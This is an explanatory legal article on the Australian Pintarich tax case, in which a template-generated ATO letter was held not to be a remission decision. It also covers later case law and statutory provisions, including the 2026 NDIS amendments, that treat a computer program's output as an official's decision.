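# The Pintarich case and Australian law on computer-generated government decisions

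## The tax letter of 8 December 2014 and the dispute it caused

The Pintarich case is an Australian tax dispute about whether a government body can disown a letter that its computer system produced. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which collects federal taxes, wrote to a taxpayer named Joseph Pintarich and agreed to accept a lump sum as the "payout figure" for his account. He borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2015 the ATO told him that he still owed $344,604.90 in interest. He argued that the letter had cancelled the interest. Justice Tracey of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), and he lost his appeal by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court, Australia's final court of appeal, refused to hear a further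 appeal.

Much of the argument was over what has to happen before a "decision" exists. Australian officials act under powers that Parliament gives them by statute. When an official, or someone acting for that official, uses such a power to settle a matter, lawyers call the result a decision.

### The power to cancel interest

Australian tax law imposes a general interest charge (GIC) on tax paid late. The charge compounds daily, and its annual rate was 10.65% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *In the interest of fairness* (2026), an official review of how the ATO handles GIC. The ATO cannot stop GIC from accruing and can only remit, or cancel, all or part of it.

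Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 gives that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who heads the ATO. Where the charge arose because someone paid late, the Commissioner must first be satisfied that one of the grounds in the section applies:

- The person did not cause the delay, and took reasonable action to deal with the circumstances behind it or their effects.
- The person did cause the delay but took reasonable action of the same kind, and remission would be fair and reasonable given the circumstances.
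- Special circumstances make remission fair and reasonable, or remission is "otherwise appropriate".

The wording was the same in 2014 as it is now. It calls for judgement about how a person behaved and why, which the Tax Ombudsman contrasts with mechanical calculation.

The Commissioner could not personally form such a view in every case, as the ATO received 126,000 remission requests in the 2025 financial year. The Commissioner therefore delegates the power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and authorised officers at lower levels use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name, so the person named at the bottom of a letter may never have seen the file.

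No tribunal can reconsider a remission request on its merits, so a taxpayer who disagrees with the outcome can formally challenge it only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the official acted within the law, not whether the outcome was the best one. Mr Pintarich used the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 (ADJR Act), the main statute for challenging federal decisions in this way.

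His argument also depended on the rule that an official who has exercised a power in a matter usually cannot exercise it again to reach a different result. Lawyers call such an official *functus officio*. Sibley (2024), in *Public Law Essentials*, gives two reasons for the rule: the people affected need certainty, and those who dislike an outcome should not be able to reopen it repeatedly. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), a judgment in the High Court of Australia restated the general position that a tribunal may correct a slip but may not revisit its decision merely because it has changed its mind.

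The rule has exceptions, because the statute that grants a power can displace it. Section 33(1) of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 lets an official exercise a power "from time to time as occasion requires", and an article on Mondaq describes officials relying on those words to revoke earlier decisions. The exception played no part here, since both sides accepted that if the ATO had remitted the interest in 2014, it had no power to decide the matter again in 2016.

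### The debt and the telephone call

Mr Pintarich had not filed his tax returns for the 2010 to 2013 financial years on time. In early November 2014 the ATO assessed him for all four years, with 2010 accounting for $807,797.95 of the tax. His statement of account of 10 November showed a debt of $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was GIC.

On 24 November his accountant, Drew Smith, asked the ATO to remit all of the GIC. The request went to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in the Hobart office. Mr Celantano wanted more information, particularly about a claim that Family Court proceedings between Mr Pintarich and his former wife had delayed the returns. Mr Smith replied by email on 4 December, and on that day or the next Mr Celantano and Mr Pintarich spoke by telephone. Justice Tracey had two accounts of the call before him.

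| | Mr Pintarich's affidavit | Mr Celantano's note, made at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The debt | $818,765.60 in tax and $337,411.96 in GIC | $821,762.75 in tax and $344,216.13 in GIC |
| Means of paying | He had no money for tax or interest and faced bankruptcy, but a land development would give him about $820,000 in equity | He would remortgage a commercial property and pay the tax before Christmas or in early January |
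| Effect of paying | If he could pay by February 2015, "it will all be over and done with" | The ATO required the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge" |
| Next step | He asked for it in writing "so I can take it to the bank" | The officer would contact the accountant to formalise the arrangement |

The two accounts differ only on what payment would achieve. Justice Tracey observed that both could be true if "it" meant the dispute over the unpaid tax. He also thought it conceivable that Mr Pintarich took the officer to mean the whole debt, including interest.

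Mr Celantano spoke to the accountant, Mr Smith, shortly afterwards. According to his note, he told Mr Smith too that the ATO wanted the tax paid in full while it reviewed the remission request. He then entered a lump sum of $821,762.75, due on 30 January 2015, in the ATO's processing system. He gave as his reasons a passage copied from ATO guidance on when to let people pay by instalments. Nothing in the note reads as a finding under section 8AAG.

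### A letter from a template

On 8 December the ATO sent Mr Pintarich a letter headed "Payment arrangement for your Income Tax Account debt". It had a Deputy Commissioner's name but no signature, which made no legal difference. The ATO thanked him for promising to pay his "outstanding account" and agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. In the next paragraph, it described this "payout figure" as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge (GIC) amount", calculated to the payment date. The ATO warned of possible legal action if he missed that date, but did not mention his remission request or any interest that would remain after he paid.

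The lump sum was $17,352.68 more than the primary tax of $821,762.75 and $317,672.29 less than the total on the November statement. The ATO had given up more than $300,000 if payment cleared the whole account, but nothing if the sum covered only the tax and some weeks of new interest, because Pintarich would still owe the old interest.

Mr Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. He told the court that he had "keyed in" information to a "template bulk issue letter", one of "hundreds of template letters around". The system generated the text and sent the letter from another place, and he did not read it first. He also said, in evidence recounted by the Federal Court of Australia on appeal, that the interest component "shouldn't have been in there". Nobody produced evidence of which template he had chosen or what its standard terms were, so the court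 never learned exactly how the error arose.

Mr Celantano meant to send a letter and entered the data for it, and software supplied the words. No program assessed Mr Pintarich's reasons for paying late or worked out whether he deserved relief, so the process was not fully automated. Section 8AAG contains nothing about computers, although some other Acts treat a program's output as an official's decision.

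The ATO still routinely uses template letters in this part of its work. The Tax Ombudsman found in 2026 that many officers relied heavily on standard paragraphs when refusing remission, and that some were reluctant to change wording they regarded as approved. Taxpayers had complained that artificial intelligence seemed to be writing the letters. The Ombudsman found that it was not, and attributed that impression to cutting and pasting.

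Mr Celantano also believed that he had no authority to grant the request, because an internal ATO policy set $75,000 as the most that an officer of his rank should remit. He was mistaken, since his legal authorisation had no monetary limit, as both sides came to accept during argument. The mistake nevertheless helped the ATO, because an officer who thought he could not remit more than $75,000 was unlikely to have decided to remit four times that amount.

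Mr Pintarich took the letter to his bank, ANZ, which relied on it in lending him the money. He paid the $839,115.43 on 30 January 2015. By then the ATO had sent him three more statements of account, each showing a larger balance than the last. The first, issued three days after the letter, put the debt at $1,166,902.00.

### Two refusals and a partial remission

On 23 February 2015 Mr Smith emailed Mr Celantano a copy of the letter and asked for an update. Mr Celantano replied the same day that the ATO was still reviewing the remission request and that the agreement had been to pay the primary debt. Within minutes Mr Smith wrote back that the letter gave a different figure, that ANZ had made the loan only because of the letter, and that his client could not borrow any more.

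In April Mr Celantano sent a more senior officer a memorandum with findings on each of the section 8AAG grounds. He recommended remitting only the interest that had accrued since the request, because the ATO had been slow to respond. In a letter to Mr Pintarich on 15 May 2015, a second Deputy Commissioner largely followed this recommendation. He refused full remission but remitted the interest running from 2 January 2015, and gave Mr Pintarich 14 days to pay the remaining $344,604.90.

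Mr Smith asked for reconsideration in June. On 18 August, when the debt had reached $361,222.47, the same Deputy Commissioner refused again. He added that the ATO had issued the December letter "in error", because its figure left out much of the interest already accrued. But he allowed Mr Pintarich to apply once more with better financial information. Mr Smith applied in October, having put on record that his client still believed he owed nothing.

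A different officer, the Deputy Commissioner whose name had appeared on the original letter, granted a partial remission on 13 May 2016. He acknowledged that the ATO had wrongly advised Mr Pintarich that $839,115.43 would satisfy the debt, and that Mr Pintarich had borrowed money as a result. But he thought the later statements of account should have alerted Mr Pintarich that the interest was still outstanding.

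### The challenge and Justice Tracey's answer

Mr Pintarich asked the court to set aside the partial remission of May 2016. He had no reason to challenge the December 2014 letter, which he read as entirely favourable to him. He argued that the ATO had already remitted the GIC in 2014, so by 2016 no interest remained to consider and the power to remit it was exhausted. He relied on two grounds in the ADJR Act: that the decision-maker lacked jurisdiction and that the statute did not authorise the decision. The ATO replied that it had made no remission decision in December 2014.

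His lawyers relied mainly on the text of the letter. It came in the Deputy Commissioner's name, referred to the "outstanding account", and described the sum as a payout figure that included GIC. Nothing in it indicated that it was interim. They also submitted that the letter was in substantially the same form as those the ATO had used to tell other taxpayers of remission decisions. They argued that it did not matter whether Mr Celantano was conscious of having decided anything.

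Justice Tracey dismissed the application on 22 August 2017. He treated whether a decision had been made as a question of fact, and the letter as only evidence on that question. He took the legal standard from *Guss v Commissioner of Taxation* (2006), in which Justice Greenwood had held that a decision requires the decision-maker to reach a determination through some deliberation, assessment or analysis. Justice Greenwood had also discussed an older case on the ADJR Act, in which the judge required both a mental process by which an official reaches a conclusion and an overt act expressing that conclusion, such as sending a notice.

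Justice Tracey found that Mr Celantano had made some decisions in early December, but not one about remission. To decide the remission request, he would have had to consider it, work out whether any ground in section 8AAG applied, and satisfy himself that he had the authority. He had done none of this. He had spoken to Mr Pintarich on a Thursday or Friday and the letter went out on the Monday, and the judge thought it unlikely that he had decided the request over the weekend. His email in February and memorandum in April indicated that he thought the request was still open, though the judge accepted that they could not settle what had happened in December. The note of the telephone call carries more weight, because Mr Celantano wrote it before any dispute arose and had no independent memory of the conversation by the time of the trial.

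Justice Tracey also doubted Mr Pintarich's reading of the letter, which he called "strained". He preferred to read the lump sum as the primary tax plus the interest that would accrue up to 30 January, and he pointed to a January statement showing $2,198.15 of new GIC for the period from 2 to 8 January, or about $314 a day. The extra $17,352.68 in the letter, spread over the 53 days to the payment date, comes to about $327 a day, so the figures fit his explanation fairly well. They do not explain why the ATO would call the result a payout figure, and he conceded that the wording was unclear and that the ATO had more or less admitted this in its later letters.

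The judge held that, even if the letter meant what Mr Pintarich said it did, the surrounding circumstances did not show that Mr Celantano or anyone else had decided to remit the interest. The partial remission of May 2016 therefore stood, and Mr Pintarich had to pay the ATO's costs. He appealed but did not challenge any of the findings of fact.

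## The Full Federal Court's ruling and Justice Kerr's dissent

A Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, made up of three judges, dismissed Mr Pintarich's appeal on 25 May 2018. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington wrote the majority judgment, and Justice Kerr dissented. All three thought Justice Tracey had misread the letter.

The majority held that, on the letter's natural reading, the ATO had agreed to take $839,115.43 in full discharge of the tax and interest on the November statement of account. They read "Income Tax Account debt" in the heading and "outstanding account" in the first sentence as references to that statement, which covered tax and GIC together. They thought "payout figure" suggested that payment would clear the debt, and that the sentence about GIC suggested that the figure covered all interest up to 30 January. Mr Celantano had said on the telephone that the ATO wanted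 the tax paid while it considered remission, but the majority treated this as a statement of position in an ambiguous conversation. His own note went on to record that the ATO would agree to "the payment in full".

The ATO had told Mr Pintarich in writing that it would give up more than $300,000 of interest if he paid on time. The judges disagreed about whether the ATO had made a decision to do so.

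### The majority's two-part test

Both sides accepted that the ATO could use its power under section 8AAG only by making a decision to remit. The majority held that such a decision requires both a mental process by which an official reaches a conclusion and an overt act that expresses that conclusion. They took this test from Justice Finn's 1999 judgment in *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs*.

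In that case a member of the Refugee Review Tribunal signed his decision on 12 June 1998 and gave it to the registry staff. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions. The staff did not seal the copies until 16 June, and the registry's letter to the applicant was dated 18 June. If the member had already decided the case on 12 June, he was *functus officio* and could not consider the new material. Justice Finn held that the member had decided it that day. He wrote that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an overt act that makes the conclusion final, so the decision-maker can no longer revisit it at will. Three appeal judges accepted that description in 2000, though they disagreed about how it applied to the facts.

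The *Pintarich* majority acknowledged that the argument in *Semunigus* was only about the overt act, since nobody there doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion. They still thought Justice Finn had accurately described what a decision generally involves, and they saw no reason why his description should not cover the remission of GIC. They also listed later judgments that had approved his words, one of them from a 2017 bench that included Justice Kerr.

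The unchallenged findings of fact then settled the appeal, because Mr Celantano was the only officer considering the remission request and had not reached a conclusion on it. He had concluded that Mr Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay, but the majority regarded this as separate from cancelling interest. They also corrected a remark by Justice Tracey that might suggest Mr Celantano had been thinking about the interest up to the payment date, when his evidence was that he had not thought about it at all.

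The majority could have reached the same result on narrower grounds. Section 8AAG allows the Commissioner to remit late-payment interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, and nothing indicated that Mr Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. The majority said this might be a further reason to find that there was no decision, but found it unnecessary to decide the point. A holding based on the word "satisfied" would have applied only to powers with similar wording. The majority instead relied on a general test for what counts as a decision, which later courts and agencies could try to apply to almost any statutory power.

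The majority accepted that people might think it unfair for the ATO to go back on its letter, and that others might wonder whether they could rely on letters from government agencies. They answered that the facts were "quite unusual" and unlikely to recur often. They reasoned that an agency that wanted to disown a letter would usually need evidence that nobody had reached the conclusion in it. This letter also did not expressly deal with the remission request and could be read in more than one way.

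The need for evidence protects people who receive these letters when, as here, the officer made a note before any dispute arose. But the agency holds that evidence, and recipients cannot check the letter against the file. This requirement gives them almost no protection when a program has handled the matter from start to finish, because the agency can easily prove that no official reached a conclusion.

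### Justice Kerr's objections

Justice Kerr agreed that Justice Finn had fairly described what usually happens when someone makes a decision, but objected to using that description to determine whether there had been a decision of any kind. Judicial review cases mostly concern purported decisions, which look like decisions but have a legal flaw that may make them invalid. Judges in those cases concentrate on what a valid decision has and a purported one lacks. The ATO, however, denied having made even a purported decision, so Justice Kerr thought the court had to identify the minimum that valid and purported decisions share. Justice Finn had been working out when a tribunal lost the power to reconsider, and did not need to identify that minimum. He introduced his description with "For present purposes", which gives Justice Kerr's argument some support.

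Justice Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the normal practices of the agency, and whether the world at large would understand the overt act as a decision. He thought the answer to both was yes. The ATO had allocated the request to Mr Celantano, who had legal authority to grant it and had discussed it with Mr Pintarich and his accountant. Mr Celantano then deliberately entered data to produce a letter and have it sent. Mr Pintarich had no warning that the letter was anything other than the outcome of those discussions.

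In Justice Kerr's view, an authorised officer in that position cannot renounce a letter by pointing to what he privately meant. He compared Mr Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, and signs and sends it without checking it. Similarly, a court order is still a decision when it fails to express what the judge intended, and judges correct such errors through a separate procedure called the slip rule. Justice Kerr illustrated the limit of his test with a tax demand from a dog catcher, which the recipient could safely ignore because a dog catcher does not even appear to have power over tax.

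The dictated letter is a difficult example for the majority. Under their test, an official who signs the wrong letter has not made the decision stated in it, even if the recipient reasonably relies on it. Clerical mistakes like this happened long before template software existed, so the problem is harder to dismiss as the result of unusual facts.

Justice Kerr also found it artificial to split the letter in two. The ATO accepted that it had made a genuine decision about the payment arrangement but denied that it had made one about interest. The figures support his point. Mr Celantano had entered a lump sum of $821,762.75, but the letter gave $839,115.43, which included interest he had never thought about. If every term of the letter required a matching mental process, the ATO had arguably not decided the size of the lump sum either.

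Justice Kerr's further claim that the payment arrangement and the remission request were "intertwined" is less convincing. A creditor can give a debtor time to pay without cancelling any of the debt, and according to his notes, Mr Celantano intended to do only that. Justice Kerr was more convincing in saying that Mr Pintarich had no way of knowing this.

Justice Kerr wrote that the expectation that a person will think before an agency acts was perhaps "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone sought a review. Some Acts, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly allowed computer programs to make decisions. He therefore doubted that cases like Mr Pintarich's would remain rare. He did not need this argument to decide the appeal, since a human officer had handled the request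 and caused the letter to go out. The argument is stronger where no officer is involved, because the majority's test, applied literally, would mean that the agency had made no decision unless a statute provided otherwise.

Justice Kerr said the outcome might also hurt ANZ. The bank had lent the money after seeing the letter, so the ruling might allow the ATO to put its own interests above a lender's. Neither side had raised the bank's position, and he did not base his conclusion on it.

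### The dispute over the polo permits

The judges also disagreed about *Polo Enterprises Australia Pty Ltd v Shire of Broome* (2015), a Western Australian Court of Appeal case. Two organisations had each applied to the Shire of Broome, a local council, for a permit to hold a polo tournament on Cable Beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and the other organisation sought a review. Chief Justice Martin held that by granting one permit the council had also decided to refuse the other, even without considering the refusal. He warned against reading Justice Finn's words to mean that a decision always requires mental engagement.

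Justice Kerr took Broome as proof that people can make decisions without any explicit mental engagement. The majority thought the case too different to help Mr Pintarich. The issue in Broome was whether there was a "decision" for the purposes of a statute that provided for review, and the facts were unusual because the beach had room for only one tournament, so approving one applicant necessarily meant refusing the other.

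That distinction is fair. The council had at least reached a conclusion from which the refusal followed, whereas giving Mr Pintarich until the end of January to pay did not imply that he would be excused the interest. But in drawing the distinction, the majority conceded that Justice Finn's description "may not be applicable in relation to all issues". If a mental process is not essential to every decision, the majority needed a reason why it was essential to this one. The word "satisfied" in section 8AAG would have supplied a reason, but the majority chose not to rely on it.

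### Arguments the court did not decide

The ATO could instead have accepted that the letter was a purported decision, but argued that it was so legally defective that the ATO could ignore it and decide again. The High Court had allowed a tribunal to do this in *Bhardwaj*. As Justice Kerr pointed out, the ATO disowned this argument and maintained that it had made no decision of any kind, so the court could not use the argument to rule in the ATO's favour.

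His dissent would therefore have moved the inquiry from whether a decision existed to whether it was valid, so not every mistaken letter would have been permanently binding. An officer's failure to consider any of the grounds in section 8AAG may well be an error that invalidates the decision. Justice Kerr did not think that anyone reading the letter could have detected such an error, because the section allows remission where it is "otherwise appropriate" and nothing in the letter ruled that out.

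Mr Pintarich never got to argue two other claims, in contract and estoppel. Estoppel can prevent someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment. At the hearing on 1 March 2018, the judges asked his barrister whether he wished to rely on either claim, and Mr Pintarich applied a week later to add both. In the contract claim, the ATO's letter would have been an offer that he accepted by paying.

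All three judges refused permission to argue the new grounds, though Justice Kerr thought they were "not without potential merit". An appeal court will not normally hear a new point if the other side might have answered it with evidence at the trial. The ATO might have called more witnesses or questioned Mr Pintarich's witnesses differently, for instance about whether relying on the letter had made him worse off. The ATO would have had good reason to dispute that, because he had used most of the borrowed money to pay tax he owed anyway. The court therefore did not decide whether someone who receives such a letter can enforce it as a contract or a promise.

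### The High Court's refusal and the critics

Mr Pintarich needed special leave, or permission, to appeal to the High Court. The court dismissed his application on 17 October 2018, and he again had to pay costs, according to the High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed for Determination* (2018). Sladen Legal's *Pintarich*, a note by two tax lawyers, reports that the court refused leave because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. A refusal of special leave sets no precedent, so the High Court has not endorsed the two-part test.

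In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Anna Huggins, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, called the refusal a missed opportunity. She also described a Senate committee exchange soon afterwards, in which Senator Eric Abetz asked how the ATO would assure taxpayers that they could rely on its correspondence. Neil Olesen, a Second Commissioner of Taxation, agreed that the letter had not been a good look and said the ATO would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

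Tax practitioners were mostly concerned about trust. Lawyers at Sladen Legal thought automated letters could now "only breed uncertainty". The Tax Institute published a comment arguing that the ATO should never have pursued the case and should treat itself as bound by what it writes. Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, came closest to defending the result. He accepted that the ATO's position "may have been technically correct", but thought it harsh to insist on the interest when an internal error had caused the problem. By his account, limitations in the ATO's system had prevented the officer from proofreading the final letter, so the mistake seems less attributable to one person's carelessness. Like Justice Kerr, he expected such cases to become more common.

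The academic criticism is broader. Ng and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Deliberation and automation*, used the case to ask whether an automated decision is a "decision" under the ADJR Act, and called for either a flexible, modern reading of existing principles or new ones. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), preferred Justice Kerr's approach. She argued that the majority's reasoning suggests that fully automated discretionary decisions may fall outside the ADJR Act, which would give agencies a "perverse incentive" to automate fully to avoid judicial review. She also pointed out that courts expect an officer to think about a matter like remission, but no rule requires the officer to check what the computer sends out.

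The majority did not present their ruling as one about the ADJR Act. Justice Tracey had drawn on cases about which decisions people can challenge under it, but all three appeal judges thought those cases gave little or no help. Nobody disputed that the ATO had made the 2016 decision Mr Pintarich was challenging, and the letter he relied on favoured him. The majority did not say whether someone who received an unfavourable computer-generated letter could go to court.

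Huggins's warning is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The ADJR Act lets people challenge decisions, and an agency that can deny having made one has an obvious defence. She cites *Grass v Slattery* (2018), a judgment of Justice Bromwich, as an example of the ruling's wider influence. Litigants can also seek review under section 39B of the Judiciary Act 1903, and she notes that they have done so more often since the High Court read "decision" in the ADJR Act narrowly in 1990.

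### Later cases and the challenge from *Baumgarten*

The second half of the majority's test, the overt act, is less contentious. In *Amir v Director of Professional Services Review* (2021), Justice Jagot of the Federal Court held that a decision must be manifested, irrevocable and final. The first half, the mental process, was more contentious in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*, which another Full Court of the Federal Court decided on 18 February 2026.

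The law firm Moray & Agnew sets out the facts in *Actions speak louder than intent*. In 2024 Celine Baumgarten posted on X about a club at a primary school. The office of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a "complaint alert", and X blocked the post in Australia. Boughey (2026) observes in *The Government is not the same as us* that an instruction from an official carries far more weight than the same words from a stranger, which may help to explain why X blocked the post after an informal alert.

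Ms Baumgarten went to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider many federal decisions on their merits. The Commissioner replied that the alert was informal and involved no use of statutory power. The Tribunal disagreed and found that the alert was in substance a removal notice under section 88 of the Online Safety Act 2021. On appeal, the Commissioner relied on *Pintarich* and *Semunigus* and argued in the *Applicants submissions in reply* that a decision includes a mental process of reaching a conclusion.

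The Full Court dismissed the appeal. Chief Justice Mortimer and Justice Beach held that an official's state of mind is relevant but does not determine whether the Tribunal can review the official's action. They said that even a purported exercise of power may be enough for review. They drew on a 1979 case in which the court let a tribunal review the cancellation of a warehouse licence even though the official might have had no power to cancel it. Justice Horan, who wrote separately, was the only judge to discuss *Pintarich* in any depth. He distinguished it because it arose under a different statute and Mr Pintarich had not sought review in a tribunal.

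Moray & Agnew conclude that *Baumgarten* has not overturned *Pintarich* but that readers should now treat the earlier case with caution. The two are easier to reconcile than that advice suggests. The *Pintarich* majority distinguished the polo case and others like it because they concerned review statutes or the jurisdiction of a review body, and *Baumgarten* belongs in the same group. The eSafety officer also meant to send the alert and disputed only its legal character, while Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion on remission at all. The combined result is still awkward for the public, because an agency may be unable to use its private intention to keep an unwelcome act from a tribunal, but can still use it to defeat someone who wants to rely on a favourable letter.

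An objective test also has difficulties. Moray & Agnew point out that Instagram did not take the post down, and that a platform that disobeys a removal notice can face a civil penalty. If the alert to X was a removal notice regardless of what the officer intended, it is unclear whether a platform breaks the law by ignoring a similar message or later restoring a post.

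## Laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Parliament can specify by statute whether a computer's output counts as an official's decision, a question the judges in *Pintarich* had to answer from general principles. Some Acts contain a computer-decision provision, which lets an official use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the official's own. The best known is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which governs how the government pays pensions and unemployment benefits. In 2026 Parliament enacted a much longer provision for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). This provision expressly covers decisions that call for judgement.

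### Section 6A of the social security law

Section 6A has two subsections. The first allows the Secretary, who heads the department responsible for welfare, to arrange for the use of computer programs "under the Secretary's control". The Secretary may use them for any purpose for which he or she may make decisions under the social security law. Under the second, a decision "made by the operation of a computer program" under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

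That wording is from the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (2015), which shows the law as of April 2015. The contents list in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (1999) shows that the Act did not include the section when Parliament passed it. Parliament added the section in 2001. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*, a reference for staff of the agency that pays benefits, still cites the section.

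The words "is taken to be" create a legal fiction. The law treats the Secretary as having made the decision, even though the Secretary has not thought about each pensioner's payment. If a program cuts a pensioner's payment, the pensioner can therefore challenge the cut as the Secretary's decision, and the department would struggle to argue that nobody made a decision.

If a court required the *Pintarich* majority's mental process under section 6A, no program could make a decision, and subsection (2) would apply to nothing. Courts try not to read a section in a way that leaves it without effect, so section 6A very probably removes the need for a human mental process in the decisions it covers.

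A law that treats a program's output as an official's decision does not make that decision lawful. The decision is open to the same legal objections as one a Secretary makes in person. Robodebt, which raised unlawful welfare debts, is the best-known example of how a decision can count as an official's and still be unlawful.

Some decisions under the same Act are harder to program than others. Under section 13, as it stood in 2015, someone who contacted the department and lodged a claim within 14 days could have the claim backdated to the first contact. A program can apply that rule by comparing two dates. Someone who took longer, up to 13 weeks, could still have the claim backdated if the Secretary was "satisfied" that special circumstances had made it impracticable to lodge it earlier. Section 6A refers to "any purposes", so on its wording it covers this decision too, but it does not set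 out how a program could be satisfied that such circumstances existed.

A programmer might write a list of acceptable reasons, such as a hospital stay or a flood, and the program would refuse anyone whose reason was not on it. The claimant could argue that the Act requires the Secretary to consider the circumstances of each case, and that nobody had done so. Section 6A would not answer that argument, which concerns whether the decision is lawful rather than who made it.

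Nor does section 6A require anyone to test a program, tell people that a program decided their case, or correct its mistakes. People have to rely on the Act's ordinary system of review. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, give two recent examples of what can go wrong in welfare:

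- In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support. The title of the Ombudsman's report described the problem as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".
- The national auditor examined the system that calculates fortnightly pension rates. It estimated that between July 2021 and June 2024 the government underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion.

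The first example is more telling because it shows that a program may apply its rules perfectly and still produce an unlawful result if nobody has updated those rules. The pension figures are harder to interpret, since a well-written program will also produce the wrong rate if a pensioner's income details are out of date.

### Would such a section have helped Mr Pintarich?

None of the judges in *Pintarich* applied a computer-decision provision to the remission of GIC. If Parliament had given the Commissioner of Taxation a power worded like section 6A, Mr Pintarich would have had to show that the letter contained a decision made by the operation of a computer program.

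The payout figure in the letter was larger than the lump sum Mr Celantano had entered, so the software had apparently added some interest. Under such a law, Mr Pintarich could have argued that if no officer had settled those terms, the program had done so.

The ATO could have replied, with good reason, that adding interest up to a payment date is only a calculation, and that no program decided whether to remit (forgive) interest that had already built up. The majority would probably have treated the software as they treated the officer and found that it had not dealt with remission at all. Justice Kerr would have found a decision even without the section. A copy of section 6A would therefore probably not have changed the result.

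Some newer provisions cover "administrative action", a wider term than "decision". In the 2026 NDIS amendments, the term includes giving a notice related to a decision. Even this would have done little to help Mr Pintarich. It would have made the letter the Commissioner's own act, but nobody disputed that the ATO had sent it. His case failed on the other half of the majority's test, which required a conclusion on remission.

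The government also does not think software needs this kind of authority just to produce letters. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which the responsible minister issued to explain the NDIS amendments, lists sending a notice and assisting a human decision-maker among the things a program can generally do without it. Provisions on computer-made decisions therefore largely leave template letters like the one in *Pintarich* to the general law.

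The result could have been different if a program had received the accountant's request, checked it against a set of rules and issued a remission. Under a computer-decision provision, that remission would have been the Commissioner's decision even though no official had reached a conclusion. The ATO would then have had to find a legal flaw in it.

### Forty-six provisions and the drafting guidance

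According to Brennan and colleagues, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 provisions for computer-made decisions in federal Acts as of 2024. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 and section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 are examples. Parliament has added these provisions one Act at a time, and Brennan and colleagues object that many have no safeguards. They want the government to audit the existing provisions and, whenever it proposes a new one, to explain why a computer should make those decisions.

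The wording differs from Act to Act. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) applies to any administrative action that the Minister or the Secretary "may or must" take under one Part of that Act, so it covers duties as well as choices. It also puts the programs under the Secretary's control even when they are used to exercise the Minister's powers, so the person responsible for a decision may not be the person in charge of the software.

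Federal drafters now have a more uniform approach. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated in March, is for agencies that want the office to draft a Bill. The office advises that legislation must expressly authorise a computer system to make an administrative decision under it. The legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Drafters usually do this with a sentence like section 6A(2).

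The office's own list of suitable nominees does not quite fit that rule because, alongside ministers and heads of agencies, it includes an agency that is a separate legal entity. Such an agency can be answerable in court, but it is not a natural person, and nominating it does not identify anyone who must oversee the program.

The office is more cautious about decisions that require judgement. Its examples include whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made "reasonable efforts", a test much like the "reasonable action" in section 8AAG. Agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that would automate such decisions. Senate committees will also check whether a program might apply fixed criteria to cases that an official ought to consider individually. Administrative lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a human's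 decision unlawful too.

The guidance is a starting point for agencies, not official policy or law. But if it is right that a program needs express authority, an agency that automates without it has a legal problem on both views in *Pintarich*. The majority's test suggests that the program's output is not a decision. On Justice Kerr's approach, the output may be a purported decision, but it is open to challenge because nobody authorised a program to make it.

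### The 2026 disability insurance amendments

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability, at a cost of more than $50 billion a year. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme and processes over 660,000 claims a day, many of them by computer. In May 2026 the government introduced a Bill to cut the scheme's growth and reduce fraud. The Bill included new sections 59B to 59E on automation, mainly because the NDIA could not process that many claims by hand. The government wanted the law to expressly authorise the automation the agency already used and to allow more.

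The House of Representatives amended the Bill's automation sections in July, and Parliament passed the Bill in August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises the later Senate amendments, lists no further changes to those sections. The sections were due to start on the seventh day after royal assent. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) is dated 20 August. If that is the date of assent, the sections took effect on 27 August 2026.

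The sections do the same basic job as section 6A, but they regulate the use of programs in far more detail.

| | Section 6A, social security | Sections 59B to 59E, NDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | The Secretary | The NDIA's chief executive |
| Supervision | Under the Secretary's "control" | Under the chief executive's "oversight", with a written arrangement |
| Scope | Any decision the Secretary may make under the social security law | Listed sections on plans, claims, payments and prices, plus any that the Minister adds |
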